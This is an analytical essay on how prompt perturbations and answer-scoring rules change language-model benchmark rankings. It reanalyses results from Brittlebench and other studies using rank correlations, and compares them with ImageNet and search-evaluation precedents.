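The models in both experiments date from 2023 or earlier. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under 15 perturbations, mainly on six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA). It ranked six open-weight models, three from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and three from Meta's Llama 3 family, and compared their ranking under each perturbation with the original ranking on the same task. The table gives the average Spearman's rho across tasks, with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with some (few-shot).

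| Perturbation | Effect on the prompt | Zero-shot rho | Few-shot rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines | Adds five line breaks at each end | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Quotation marks | Adds five quotation marks at each end | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Emotional phrase | Adds an emotional appeal | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Added paraphrase | Adds an explanatory rewording | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Missing stop words | Deletes common words such as "of" | 0.80 | 0.93 |
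| Typos | Misspells words | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Persona | Adds a role for the model | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Merged words | Joins neighboring words | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Runs of spaces | Inserts up to ten spaces at random points | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Syntactic paraphrase | Changes the sentence structure | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Spaces at the ends | Adds five spaces at each end | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Lexical paraphrase | Changes the vocabulary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
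| Split words | Breaks words in two | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Free paraphrase | Rewords without a fixed rule | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Punctuation spaces | Adds spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Padding the prompt with line breaks or quotation marks reorders the models most, although it changes no words. Including solved examples in the prompt makes the rankings more stable under every perturbation except adding spaces at the ends. The rank correlation (rho), averaged over all 15 perturbations, is 0.82 zero-shot and 0.90 few-shot.

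The accuracies show why a damaging perturbation may leave the order alone. These are zero-shot averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 57.6 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
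| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 46.7 |

Typos lower every model's score by between 7.1 and 9.3 points, and the order by average score stays the same. Quotation marks lower scores by between 4.6 and 21.6 points. Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points but drops 9.3 points more, which puts it 6.5 points behind a model half its size. The free paraphrase barely changes most scores, but it reverses the order of the two 70B Llama models, which were only 1.7 points apart.

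Romanou and colleagues also tested two commercial models not included in the rankings above, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. With these added, Qwen3-32B ranks first on the original prompts, 2.9 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in second place. Adding five spaces to each end of the prompt lowers Qwen3-32B's average to 76.1 and raises Claude's to 80.1, which puts Claude first and Qwen3-32B third.

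The largest reversal is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written answers. Qwen3-32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 65.1% to 53.8%, but with padding it trailed by 20.5% to 49.2%. Romanou and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable reasoning. The scoring program could also have produced this pattern by failing to find the final answer in the padded runs, and some of their multiple-choice results support this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7% with quotation marks in the few-shot setting, well below chance, so the program probably couldn't find an answer in many of its responses.

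### What "63% of cases" counts

Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Each case compares the models' ranking on one task before and after one perturbation, and any difference counts as a change. They do not state the number of cases, but the average correlations they report are all consistent with six models and seven tasks. With 15 perturbations, that would make 105 zero-shot cases and another 105 few-shot cases.

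Rankings can change often and still correlate highly with the originals. Six models form 15 pairs. If two neighbors swap places and nothing else moves, 14 pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is 13/15, or 0.87, and rho is 0.94. If each of the five neighboring pairs had an independent 18% chance of swapping, 63% of rankings would change. With 11 models and the same 18% chance, 86% would change, so the share of changed rankings also grows with the number of models. All ten changes to MMLU tabulated in the previous section reordered at least two models, even the removal of the subject name.

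The correlations indicate how far the rankings moved. For six models, rho is 1 minus the sum of squared rank changes divided by 35. The average rho over all 210 presumed cases is 0.86. If 63% of those rankings changed and the rest did not, the changed ones have an average rho of about 0.78, roughly what results when the first and third models trade places. The typical change is therefore bigger than one swap between neighbors, though padding accounts for a good part of this. Splitting words in the few-shot setting had a milder effect, with a rho of 0.967. At most four of the seven rankings changed in that case, and if four did, each changed by a single swap between neighbors.

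Rankings by average score were steadier than rankings on single benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues publish accuracies that allow 30 comparisons, one for each perturbation in each setting. The order by average score stayed the same in 17 of them, and two adjacent models swapped places in 11. In the other two, both few-shot, quotation marks moved Qwen3-8B from second to fourth place and typos moved Qwen3-32B from first to fourth. Line breaks in the zero-shot setting gave the lowest rho on single tasks but did not change the order by average score. Presumably the reversals on different benchmarks partly cancel out in the average.

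The typo result is odd because typos hardly changed the few-shot rankings on single tasks. A rho of 0.951 allows only one fall of three places across all seven tasks. Qwen3-32B's average therefore probably fell because its score collapsed on one benchmark, which would not be visible on a leaderboard that shows only averages.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score, which is the share of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers that comes from answers flipping between variants of the same question. If p is the share of a question's variants that the model gets right, this part of the variance is the average of p × (1 − p) across questions. The rest is the variance of p across questions, which reflects their difficulty. Brittleness was about one half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each variant only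 once, so the score also includes any randomness in the models' output. The score is weak evidence about rankings, because it counts flips even when they cancel out in a model's total score or when other models flip on the same questions, so two very brittle models may never change places.

### Which edits reorder most

Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:" or leaving out the subject name reversed the order of only one or two of 55 model pairs. Each of those edits changes one small element, and most of the single edits that Sclar and colleagues tried also had small effects. This is consistent with their higher reversal rate of 14%, which comes from templates that can differ in several elements at once.

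Line breaks and quotation marks around the prompt change the ranking of the newer models far more than misspelled or reworded questions do. The older models were also sensitive to the wording of instructions, most of all on LMENTRY, whose prompts contained no example of the expected answer. This result, along with the benefit of solved examples for the newer models, makes it plausible that edits do most harm when they leave the expected form of the answer unclear. That does not explain every result, since Sclar and colleagues scored only the probabilities of valid answers and still found large effects with five examples in the prompt.

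### Whether the edits preserve meaning

Changing separators or capitalization almost certainly doesn't change a question's meaning, but paraphrasing it might, so Mizrahi and colleagues had people check whether their paraphrases kept the original meaning.

The evidence that edits preserve crucial information is narrower for the newer perturbations. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 examples of the four riskiest edits (typos, missing stop words, merged words and split words), and it found that all but five (99.8%) kept all crucial information. Three experts labeled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 94% of the time. The check did not cover padding, which changes no words, or added personas, which arguably change the instruction. Adding a persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's zero-shot score by 14.8 points and each Qwen3 model's by less than one.

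The check also tested only whether the question could still be answered, so a question could pass even if it had become harder to read. In the typo condition, each word had a 50% chance of being selected for misspelling. Models differ in their ability to handle such text, and people who type carelessly will notice the difference. When typos reverse the order of two models, both rankings may be right, the original about knowledge and the new one about knowledge combined with tolerance for noise.

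The claim that the edits preserve meaning is weakest on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% because the model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run. The checks on multiple-choice questions do not extend to HumanEval, where a stray space inside a name is a programming error.

Padding a question, for example by putting five quotation marks before it, reorders the six models more than typos do. Few people would type a question that way, and a model that still answers correctly has shown no extra knowledge and little skill that a user would value. The best evidence that the newer models are fragile therefore comes from the perturbation least likely to measure anything useful.

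## The case that rankings hold while scores fall

Romanou and colleagues tested six open-weight models and found that typos lowered each model's score by between 7 and 9 points but didn't change the order by average score. Some researchers consider this pattern normal. In their view, a benchmark that poorly measures how much a model knows can still be good for comparing models, just as a bathroom scale that reads 3 kilos too low still shows who is heavier.

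In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another. He grants that accuracies seldom do, even between similar datasets, and concludes that rankings are the main thing science gets out of benchmarks.

### Precedents in search and image recognition

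Researchers who build search engines faced the same problem decades ago. They compare systems on a test collection of documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. People often disagree about relevance, so a system's score depends on who did the judging. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined whether the ranking of systems also depends on the judges. According to NIST, the US standards institute that ran the experiment, it used three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 queries and ranked the same systems under different combinations of them. NIST gives the average tau between the rankings as 0.938, so about 3% of pairs of systems changed order on average.

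Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment with modern systems. Eight researchers rejudged the documents for 43 queries, with two researchers assigned to each query. They often disagreed with the original judgments, and scores generally fell, but tau was still 0.88 or 0.90, depending on how the judgments were combined. The least stable systems, which include the leaders, were those that used large language models or had learned from their output. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the original judgments have fitted such systems to those judges' opinions. A high tau for the whole table can therefore hide movement near the top, where most readers look.

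The best-known precedent in machine learning comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but there were few changes in the order of the models. On ImageNet, resnet152 dropped from 78.3% to 67.0% and stayed 21st, and AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. The order was less stable at the top, where the leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but those two had originally been only 0.4 points apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

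Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Each image has a difficulty, and across the test set the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a skill s. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s minus the difficulty), then the classifier's accuracy on the whole test is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

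A new test set changes μ and σ, but they are the same for every classifier. Because Φ is an increasing function, the classifier with the higher skill still has the higher accuracy.

But the gaps between classifiers can change a lot. Suppose two classifiers score 98% and 90%, and harder images lower the value inside the outer brackets by 0.5 for both. Their accuracies fall to 94% and 78%, so the lead doubles from 8 points to 16. Gaps also widened on the real test sets, where each extra point of accuracy on the original images corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

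Recht and colleagues warn against taking this model as the true explanation. The model assumes that difficulty is the same for all classifiers. Selection bias breaks that assumption, because an option order that hinders one language model can help another.

Much of the drop came from how the new test was built. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the original images by using the share of crowd workers who agreed with each label, with about ten workers per image. With so few workers, some harder images got high agreement by chance and were included. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed every image to 40 workers and found average agreement of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

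Models can also keep their order while the gaps between them change. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that ImageNet rankings are largely consistent across several scoring rules, but that one model's gains over another shrank when experts accepted more than one label per image.

Hardt himself doubts that the stability of the ImageNet years extends to language model benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones. Separate benchmarks also rank models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) address this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by training every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Without that step, the average tau between 24 benchmarks for 61 models is 0.52, according to *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually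 Agree* (2026), so on average two benchmarks disagree about the order of roughly one pair of models in four.

Those comparisons are between tests with different questions, so a ranking may hold under a perturbation even if it would not hold on another benchmark.

### Paraphrased questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, RACE and SciQ. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question. The answer options, their order and the instructions stayed the same.

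Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 versions of each benchmark, randomly choosing the original wording or one of the paraphrases for each question. They then ranked the models by median accuracy over those versions. Tau between this ranking and the ranking from the original wording was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks.

Most scores fell. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models typically scored lower on the mixed versions than on the original wording, five scored about the same and one scored higher. The average loss could be anything from 1 to 5 points. The models averaged 54% on both the first and last paraphrases, compared with about 59% on the original wording if each benchmark counts equally, or 55% if each question does.

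Individual answers also changed across the six wordings. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions on each benchmark.

The design helps keep the rankings stable. Each question has its own paraphrases, so an awkward one that confuses a particular model affects only one of its answers, and over thousands of questions these effects largely cancel out. Taking the median of 1,000 versions smooths the scores further. But a new prompt template or a reworded instruction applies to every question, so any advantage it gives one model adds up. The high taus that Lunardi and colleagues report are therefore compatible with the reversals that Sclar and colleagues and Mizrahi and colleagues found.

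The six models at the bottom of the table all average 24%, and their scores on each benchmark are almost identical: 22% on ARC-Challenge, 25% on HellaSwag and 23% on MMLU. A model that always picked the same option would get similar scores. On the standard MMLU test, for example, the first option is correct for 22.9% of the questions. If the six models did answer that way, no paraphrase could change their scores, which complicates the result.

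Such ties affect tau in two ways. The six models form 15 of the 561 pairs in the panel. If their scores are exactly equal, these pairs count as neither agreements nor disagreements, and plain tau cannot exceed 546/561, or 0.97, even when no score changes. A common variant, tau-b, corrects for this by adjusting the denominator. If the scores differ by a question or two, the order of the six is meaningless, but it will stay the same after the paraphrasing and count as 15 agreements.

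The larger effect comes from the 168 pairs between the six and the other 28 models, since most of those pairs are too far apart to reverse. Suppose tau is 0.90 for all 34 models and every reversal is among the other 28. Then 28 of the 378 pairs among those models reversed, and tau for them alone is 0.85. Their ranking would still be fairly stable, but less so than a reader would assume from the 0.90.

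The paraphrases also need a better check. Lunardi and colleagues treat the equal averages on the first and last paraphrases as a sign that the wordings are equivalent, but this comparison would miss an error common to all five paraphrases. They say that manual checks are still to come.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested changes of vocabulary separately from changes of grammar. They tested 23 models, with no solved examples in the prompt, on MMLU and two tests without answer options, SQuAD and AMEGA. In SQuAD, the model has to find an answer in a Wikipedia passage. AMEGA consists of open questions about 20 medical cases, and an LLM judge marks the answers against clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

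For the first perturbation, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms throughout each item, including the answer options on MMLU. For the second, a program analyzed each sentence and the same model rearranged it, for instance from active to passive, while keeping the words. The table gives the average loss and tau, with the lower end of tau's 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Test | Loss with synonyms | Tau | Loss with new syntax | Tau |
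|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 0.98 (0.93) | 1.64 points | 0.99 (0.97) |
| SQuAD (F1, word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.38 points | 0.93 (0.83) | 2.72 points | 0.87 (0.75) |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.89 (0.80) | 0.54 points | 0.87 (0.75) |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle, contrary to the case made in this section. They call two rankings strictly equivalent when tau is reliably above 0.9, and only MMLU meets that standard. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD when words were replaced with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th when the syntax was changed.

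Even at their lowest tau, 0.87, only about 6% of the 253 pairs reversed. The leaders mostly kept their places too. GPT-OSS-120b came first on all three versions of MMLU and of AMEGA, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 on all three versions of SQuAD. Under exact-match scoring, however, Mistral Large led on the original SQuAD questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash led on the version with synonyms.

The models kept their order best on the test where their scores fell most, which supports the view that a fall in scores is weak evidence of a change in ranking. The spread of the scores helps explain this. On MMLU, 20 of the 23 models score between 57% and 86%. On SQuAD, 20 of them have F1 scores between 84 and 94, so smaller differences in their losses are enough to reverse the order of two models. SQuAD's ranking is also more exposed to chance because this experiment used only 1,000 of its questions,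 compared with 15,858 for MMLU.

### Why a loss of nine points left the order alone

Eight of the models scored 80% or more on the original MMLU questions.

| Model | Original | Loss with synonyms | Score with synonyms | Score with new syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 76.4 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 76.1 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 8.8 | 76.1 | 82.8 |
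| GPT-OSS-20b | 81.4 | 9.6 | 71.8 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.7 | 8.3 | 72.4 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 71.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| Mistral Large | 80.0 | 9.4 | 70.6 | 78.0 |

The synonyms lowered GPT-OSS-120b's score by 9.7 points, which would have moved it from first place to last if the other models' scores had not changed. But all eight models lost between 8.3 and 9.7 points, and two models swap places only when the leader's extra loss exceeds its original lead. This clearly happened once, when GPT-OSS-20b, which had led GPT-4.1-mini by 0.7 points, lost 1.3 points more and finished 0.6 behind. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash finished tied to one decimal place.

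Among the other 15 models, too, only one pair clearly swapped places, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, which had been 0.8 points apart. Two reversals in 253 pairs give a tau of 0.984, and counting the tie as a third gives 0.976, both of which round to the published 0.98. The syntax changes reversed one pair, Mistral Small and Gemma 3 27B, which had been 0.1 points apart.

Across the whole panel, more accurate models tended to lose more points to synonyms. Losses averaged 9.2 points for the eight strongest models, 8.8 for the ten between 60% and 80%, and 3.2 for the five below 60%. The gap between the best and worst models therefore narrowed from 72.8 points to 62.8, whereas the new image test sets had widened the gaps between models. Neither change reorders models as long as the same rule relates old scores to new ones for every model.

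Guessing alone could cause much of the compression. Suppose that synonyms make a share x of the questions unanswerable, and that every model then guesses among the four options on those questions. A model with an original accuracy of p percent falls to

25 + (1 − x)(p − 25).

A model loses x(p − 25) points. The loss is largest for the strongest models and zero for a model that was already guessing. Every lead shrinks by the same proportion, so only chance can change the order.

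With x = 0.18, which fits the published scores best, the formula predicts average losses of 10.3 points for the eight strongest models and 8.0 for the ten that started between 60% and 80%. The observed losses were 9.2 and 8.8. For Gemma 3 1B, which started at 38.8%, it predicts a loss of 2.5 points, and the observed loss was 2.7. The fit is good for such a crude assumption, but the strongest models lost somewhat less than predicted, perhaps because they can work out what an odd synonym was meant to convey.

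The same calculation casts doubt on Kostić and colleagues' inference that larger models are less robust on MMLU. They report that larger models lost more points, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the logarithm of model size. But small models that score near the guessing rate have few points to lose. Qwen3-4B lost 24% of its lead over guessing, while the larger Qwen3-235B lost 16%.

### Damaged questions

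The example that Kostić and colleagues print makes it plausible that some questions became unanswerable. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". After the synonym replacement, the correct option reads "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong options include "Equilibrium regulation" and "Anticipation-benefit". Although instructed to preserve technical terms, the rewriting model replaced them here.

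Someone who knows Maslow's theory can probably still answer this question. Other questions may test the technical term itself, and failing to recognize a made-up substitute doesn't show a gap in a model's knowledge. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten questions, so we don't know how many were damaged.

Their other results fit this explanation. The syntax changes left "Hierarchy of needs" intact and lowered MMLU scores by only 1.64 points. On SQuAD, where the instructions protected the correct answer in the passage, synonyms lowered scores by 3.38 points. Neither comparison is decisive, because a parser limited the syntax changes to certain constructions and SQuAD is a different kind of task.

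Kostić and colleagues suggest another cause, that models are overfitted to the benchmark's exact wording. Lunardi and colleagues raise the same possibility because somewhat more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, which models are more likely to have seen in training. That correlation was −0.33 across only six benchmarks and was not significant. Memorization would also have to affect models almost equally to explain the MMLU results, since the eight strongest models come from five developers and their losses differ by at most 1.4 points. Damaged questions would produce such similar losses without any coincidence. Testing experts who had never seen the benchmark on both versions would help to settle the matter, because they would lose accuracy only if the new questions were harder.

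Damaged questions would weaken the claim that the original scores overstate what models can do, as Engstrom and colleagues' correction did for much of the ImageNet drop. They would also make the stable ranking a little less impressive, because a question that no model can answer any longer cannot test whether wording favors some models over others. However, if about 18% of the questions were damaged, the other 82% still tested the models with different vocabulary, and only two or three of the 253 pairs of models changed order.

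## The case that reversals come from how answers are scored

A model's score can fall after a change of template because the model answered worse, or because it gave the same answer in a form that the scoring rule missed. Hua and colleagues argue that the second reason explains much of the instability reported in the literature. On this view, a model often gives the right answer under every template, and the ranking changes when the rule misses more right answers from one model than from another.

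### Three programs for one test

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face traced the difference to the scoring programs. It ran eight models through three programs, with five solved examples in each prompt, and found that each program compared something different.

The original MMLU program uses symbol scoring, so it compares only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, checks whether the text the model would write matches the correct letter. If the most probable next word is "Zygote", the model gets no point, even if it ranks the correct letter above the other three. EleutherAI's Harness, as of January 2023, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of the letter followed by the option's text. The leaderboard's first scores came from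 that version.

| Model | Original (letters) | HELM (written letter) | Harness (letter and text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

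Five of the 28 pairs change order between the original program and the Harness, and all five include a Falcon model. LLaMA 65B leads Falcon 40B by 7.8 points when the program compares letters, but trails by 3.9 when it compares whole answers. Sampling error on 14,042 questions cannot explain a swing of nearly 12 points.

The three weakest models in the table support the view that scoring rules miss knowledge. They score barely above the 25% expected from guessing when judged by letters, but 33% to 35% when judged by whole answers, which suggests that letter scoring misses some of their knowledge. LLaMA 65B shows the opposite pattern and loses 14.8 points when judged by whole answers, so neither rule gives every model full credit.

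The programs also used slightly different prompts, so scoring was not the only change. If the prompts had been identical, HELM's stricter rule could only have lowered a model's score, yet Falcon 40B scored 1.3 points higher with HELM than with the original program. Still, scores from the original program and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, which suggests such details matter much less than the switch to scoring whole answers.

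Hugging Face then moved its leaderboard to an updated Harness that compares letters, as the original program does. The company also warned that limiting the answer to four letters may help weak models too much. For its 2024 results, Stanford CRFM still required models to write the letter, so two prominent leaderboards scored the same test by different rules.

### One prompt, two rankings

Alzahrani and colleagues compared symbol scoring and hybrid scoring using identical prompts with the options visible, so any difference between the two rankings comes from how the program reads the model's probabilities. Cloze scoring also removes the options from the prompt. The table covers the same 11 models as before on all of MMLU, without solved examples. The averages and the numbers of reversed pairs come from the published results for each model.

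| Scoring rule | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest score | Average selection bias (standard deviation of recalls) | Pairs reversed against symbol scoring | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 56.5 | 41.8 and 73.4 | 7.73 | | |
| Hybrid | 44.2 | 37.7 and 59.5 | 3.65 | 8 of 55 | 0.709 |
| Cloze | 44.2 | 40.4 and 49.3 | 1.65 | 13 of 55 | 0.527 |

The eight reversals under hybrid scoring are direct evidence that a scoring rule can reorder models by itself, since the models received exactly the same text. Llama2-13b rose from 9th to 5th place, and phi-2 fell from 6th to 9th. Cloze scoring changed the ranking more. Yi-6b fell from 3rd to 8th, going from 9 points ahead of Llama2-13b to 1.7 points behind.

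Cloze scoring also brought the models' scores closer together. Yi-34b lost 24 points and Llama2-7b lost only one, so the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 31.6 points to 8.9, which made reversals easier. Yi-34b and Llama2-70b still ranked 1st and 2nd under all three scoring rules.

Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise. The prompt includes all the options, as in a real multiple-choice test, and selection bias on MMLU is about half as large as with symbol scoring. They add that the method is still not completely robust to perturbations.

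In their experiment on three MMLU subjects, shuffling the options reversed 12 of the 55 model pairs under symbol scoring. Under hybrid scoring, it reversed six and separated one tied pair, for a tau of about 0.77. The published coefficient for shuffled options under hybrid scoring is lower, at 0.527, because it compares that ranking with the one from the original order under symbol scoring, so it reflects both changes. The test has only 300 questions, so the improvement from 12 reversals to six is uncertain.

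The advice has two weaknesses. Hybrid scoring lowers the average accuracy by 12 points, so it misses many answers that symbol scoring picks up. Low selection bias does not make up for that, because a model that guessed evenly among the options would also have almost none. The benefit also depends on the test. On ARC-Challenge, the average bias falls only from 6.9 to 5.5 points, and six of the 11 models become more biased. Symbol and hybrid scoring rank the models almost identically there, with two pairs reversed, so the choice between them matters less.

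### Replacing the rule with a judge

Hua and colleagues had models write out answers and used an LLM judge to mark them. They tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three free-answer ones (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). They used all 12 templates for each benchmark instead of picking out striking ones.

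The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, in whether letters or numbers label the options, and in the answer format they specify. One specifies the sentence "I have chosen option [choice]", while another ends with "Response:". A model that follows the first template would start its answer with "I", not with a letter. If a program compares the probabilities of the options right after the prompt, it does so before the point where the model would state its choice.

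The standard rule for the multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities of the options, and Hua and colleagues applied it only to the four open models. For NarrativeQA, the standard rule counts the words the response shares with the correct answer. For MATH, a program extracts the final expression and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the correct one. The judge is Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the average Spearman's rho between the rankings from different templates, and both columns of each row cover the same models.

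| Benchmark | Models | Standard rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | no standard rule | 0.81 |

These values come from the paper's table. Its text gives 0.40 for NarrativeQA under the standard rule. Its higher figures for the judge on the multiple-choice tests, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, include the three commercial models.

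Gemma 2 is the clearest case of a scoring rule missing correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it averaged 90.3% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. (The text also says that accuracy with the judge varied by 17 points, which is impossible over 12 templates with a standard deviation that small. A range of 1.7 points would fit.) The 25% score comes from the scoring rule, not from guessing, because the model wrote the correct answer to about nine in ten questions under every template.

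Under probability scoring, changing the answer labels from letters to numbers reversed the entire order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. Alzahrani and colleagues made the same kind of change when they replaced the answer symbols.

Older models have the same problem. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was also in Alzahrani and colleagues' panel, averaged 37.1% across templates under the standard rule, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. With the judge, it averaged 55.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The average for an early Mistral 7B model barely changed, from 61.3% to 62.9%. Mistral's lead over Llama 2 therefore fell from 24 points under the standard rule to 7 with the judge.

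The remedy can also be a checking program. The one for MATH recognizes different ways of writing the same expression, and the ranking was as stable with it as with the judge. NarrativeQA's scoring rule is much cruder. If the correct answer is "50 years", a model that writes "Fifty years" receives half credit because only one of the two words matches.

### What the human check found

An LLM judge could produce stable rankings by being consistently wrong, so Hua and colleagues compared its marks with people's. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, or 600 answers. The model was Gemma 2 for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini for the others. The paper reports agreement as kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

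| Benchmark | Agreement between judge and people (kappa) | Questions marked the same under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.98 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 1.00 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.98 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.67 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.86 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 0.98 | 88% |

The judge's verdicts on multiple-choice answers are almost identical to the students'. This is unsurprising because the task is easy. The judge only has to check whether the response names the correct option.

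The last column weakens the claim that the model knows the answer under every template. When people marked the answers instead of a rigid rule, Gemma 2 was still right under some templates and wrong under others on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Even on ARC-Challenge, the figure was 14%, so the answers do change with the template. Rankings depend only on totals, and Gemma 2's total on ARC-Challenge stays within about a point because it gains about as many correct answers as it loses.

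The check covered one model per benchmark. It shows that the judge marks that model's answers well, but a ranking also requires the judge to mark every model by the same standard. Gemini 2.0 Flash was both the judge and one of the ranked models, which could have biased the results in its favor. When Hua and colleagues repeated the ARC-Challenge marking with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Gemini's average was 95.9%, slightly above the 95.1% from its own marking. The averages of the four open models changed by at most 0.2 points.

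### How stable the order of four models became

With only four models, a single swap of neighbors lowers rho to 0.8, and random orders would average 0. The 0.92 on ARC-Challenge is about what would result if nine templates agreed on one order and the other three differed only by swapping Llama 3.1 and Ministral, whose averages with the judge differ by 0.9 points. The increase from 0.30 is therefore a real improvement, and little reordering remains to be explained.

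On GPQA Diamond, two templates still disagreed about the order of roughly a third of the model pairs even when the judge scored the answers. The average rho was 0.50. With four models, rho is 0.6 when two separate pairs of neighbors swap and 0.4 when one model moves two places, and either change reverses two of the six pairs. The scoring rule cannot account for this disagreement, because the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. The inconsistent answers on nearly half of the questions are a more likely cause.

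OpenbookQA falls between the other two tests, with an average disagreement of slightly more than one swap of neighboring models. Together, the three multiple-choice tests support the claim that probability scoring greatly exaggerates how much templates reorder these four models, and that the amount of disagreement left without it depends on the test. This claim is narrower than the one in the paper's abstract.

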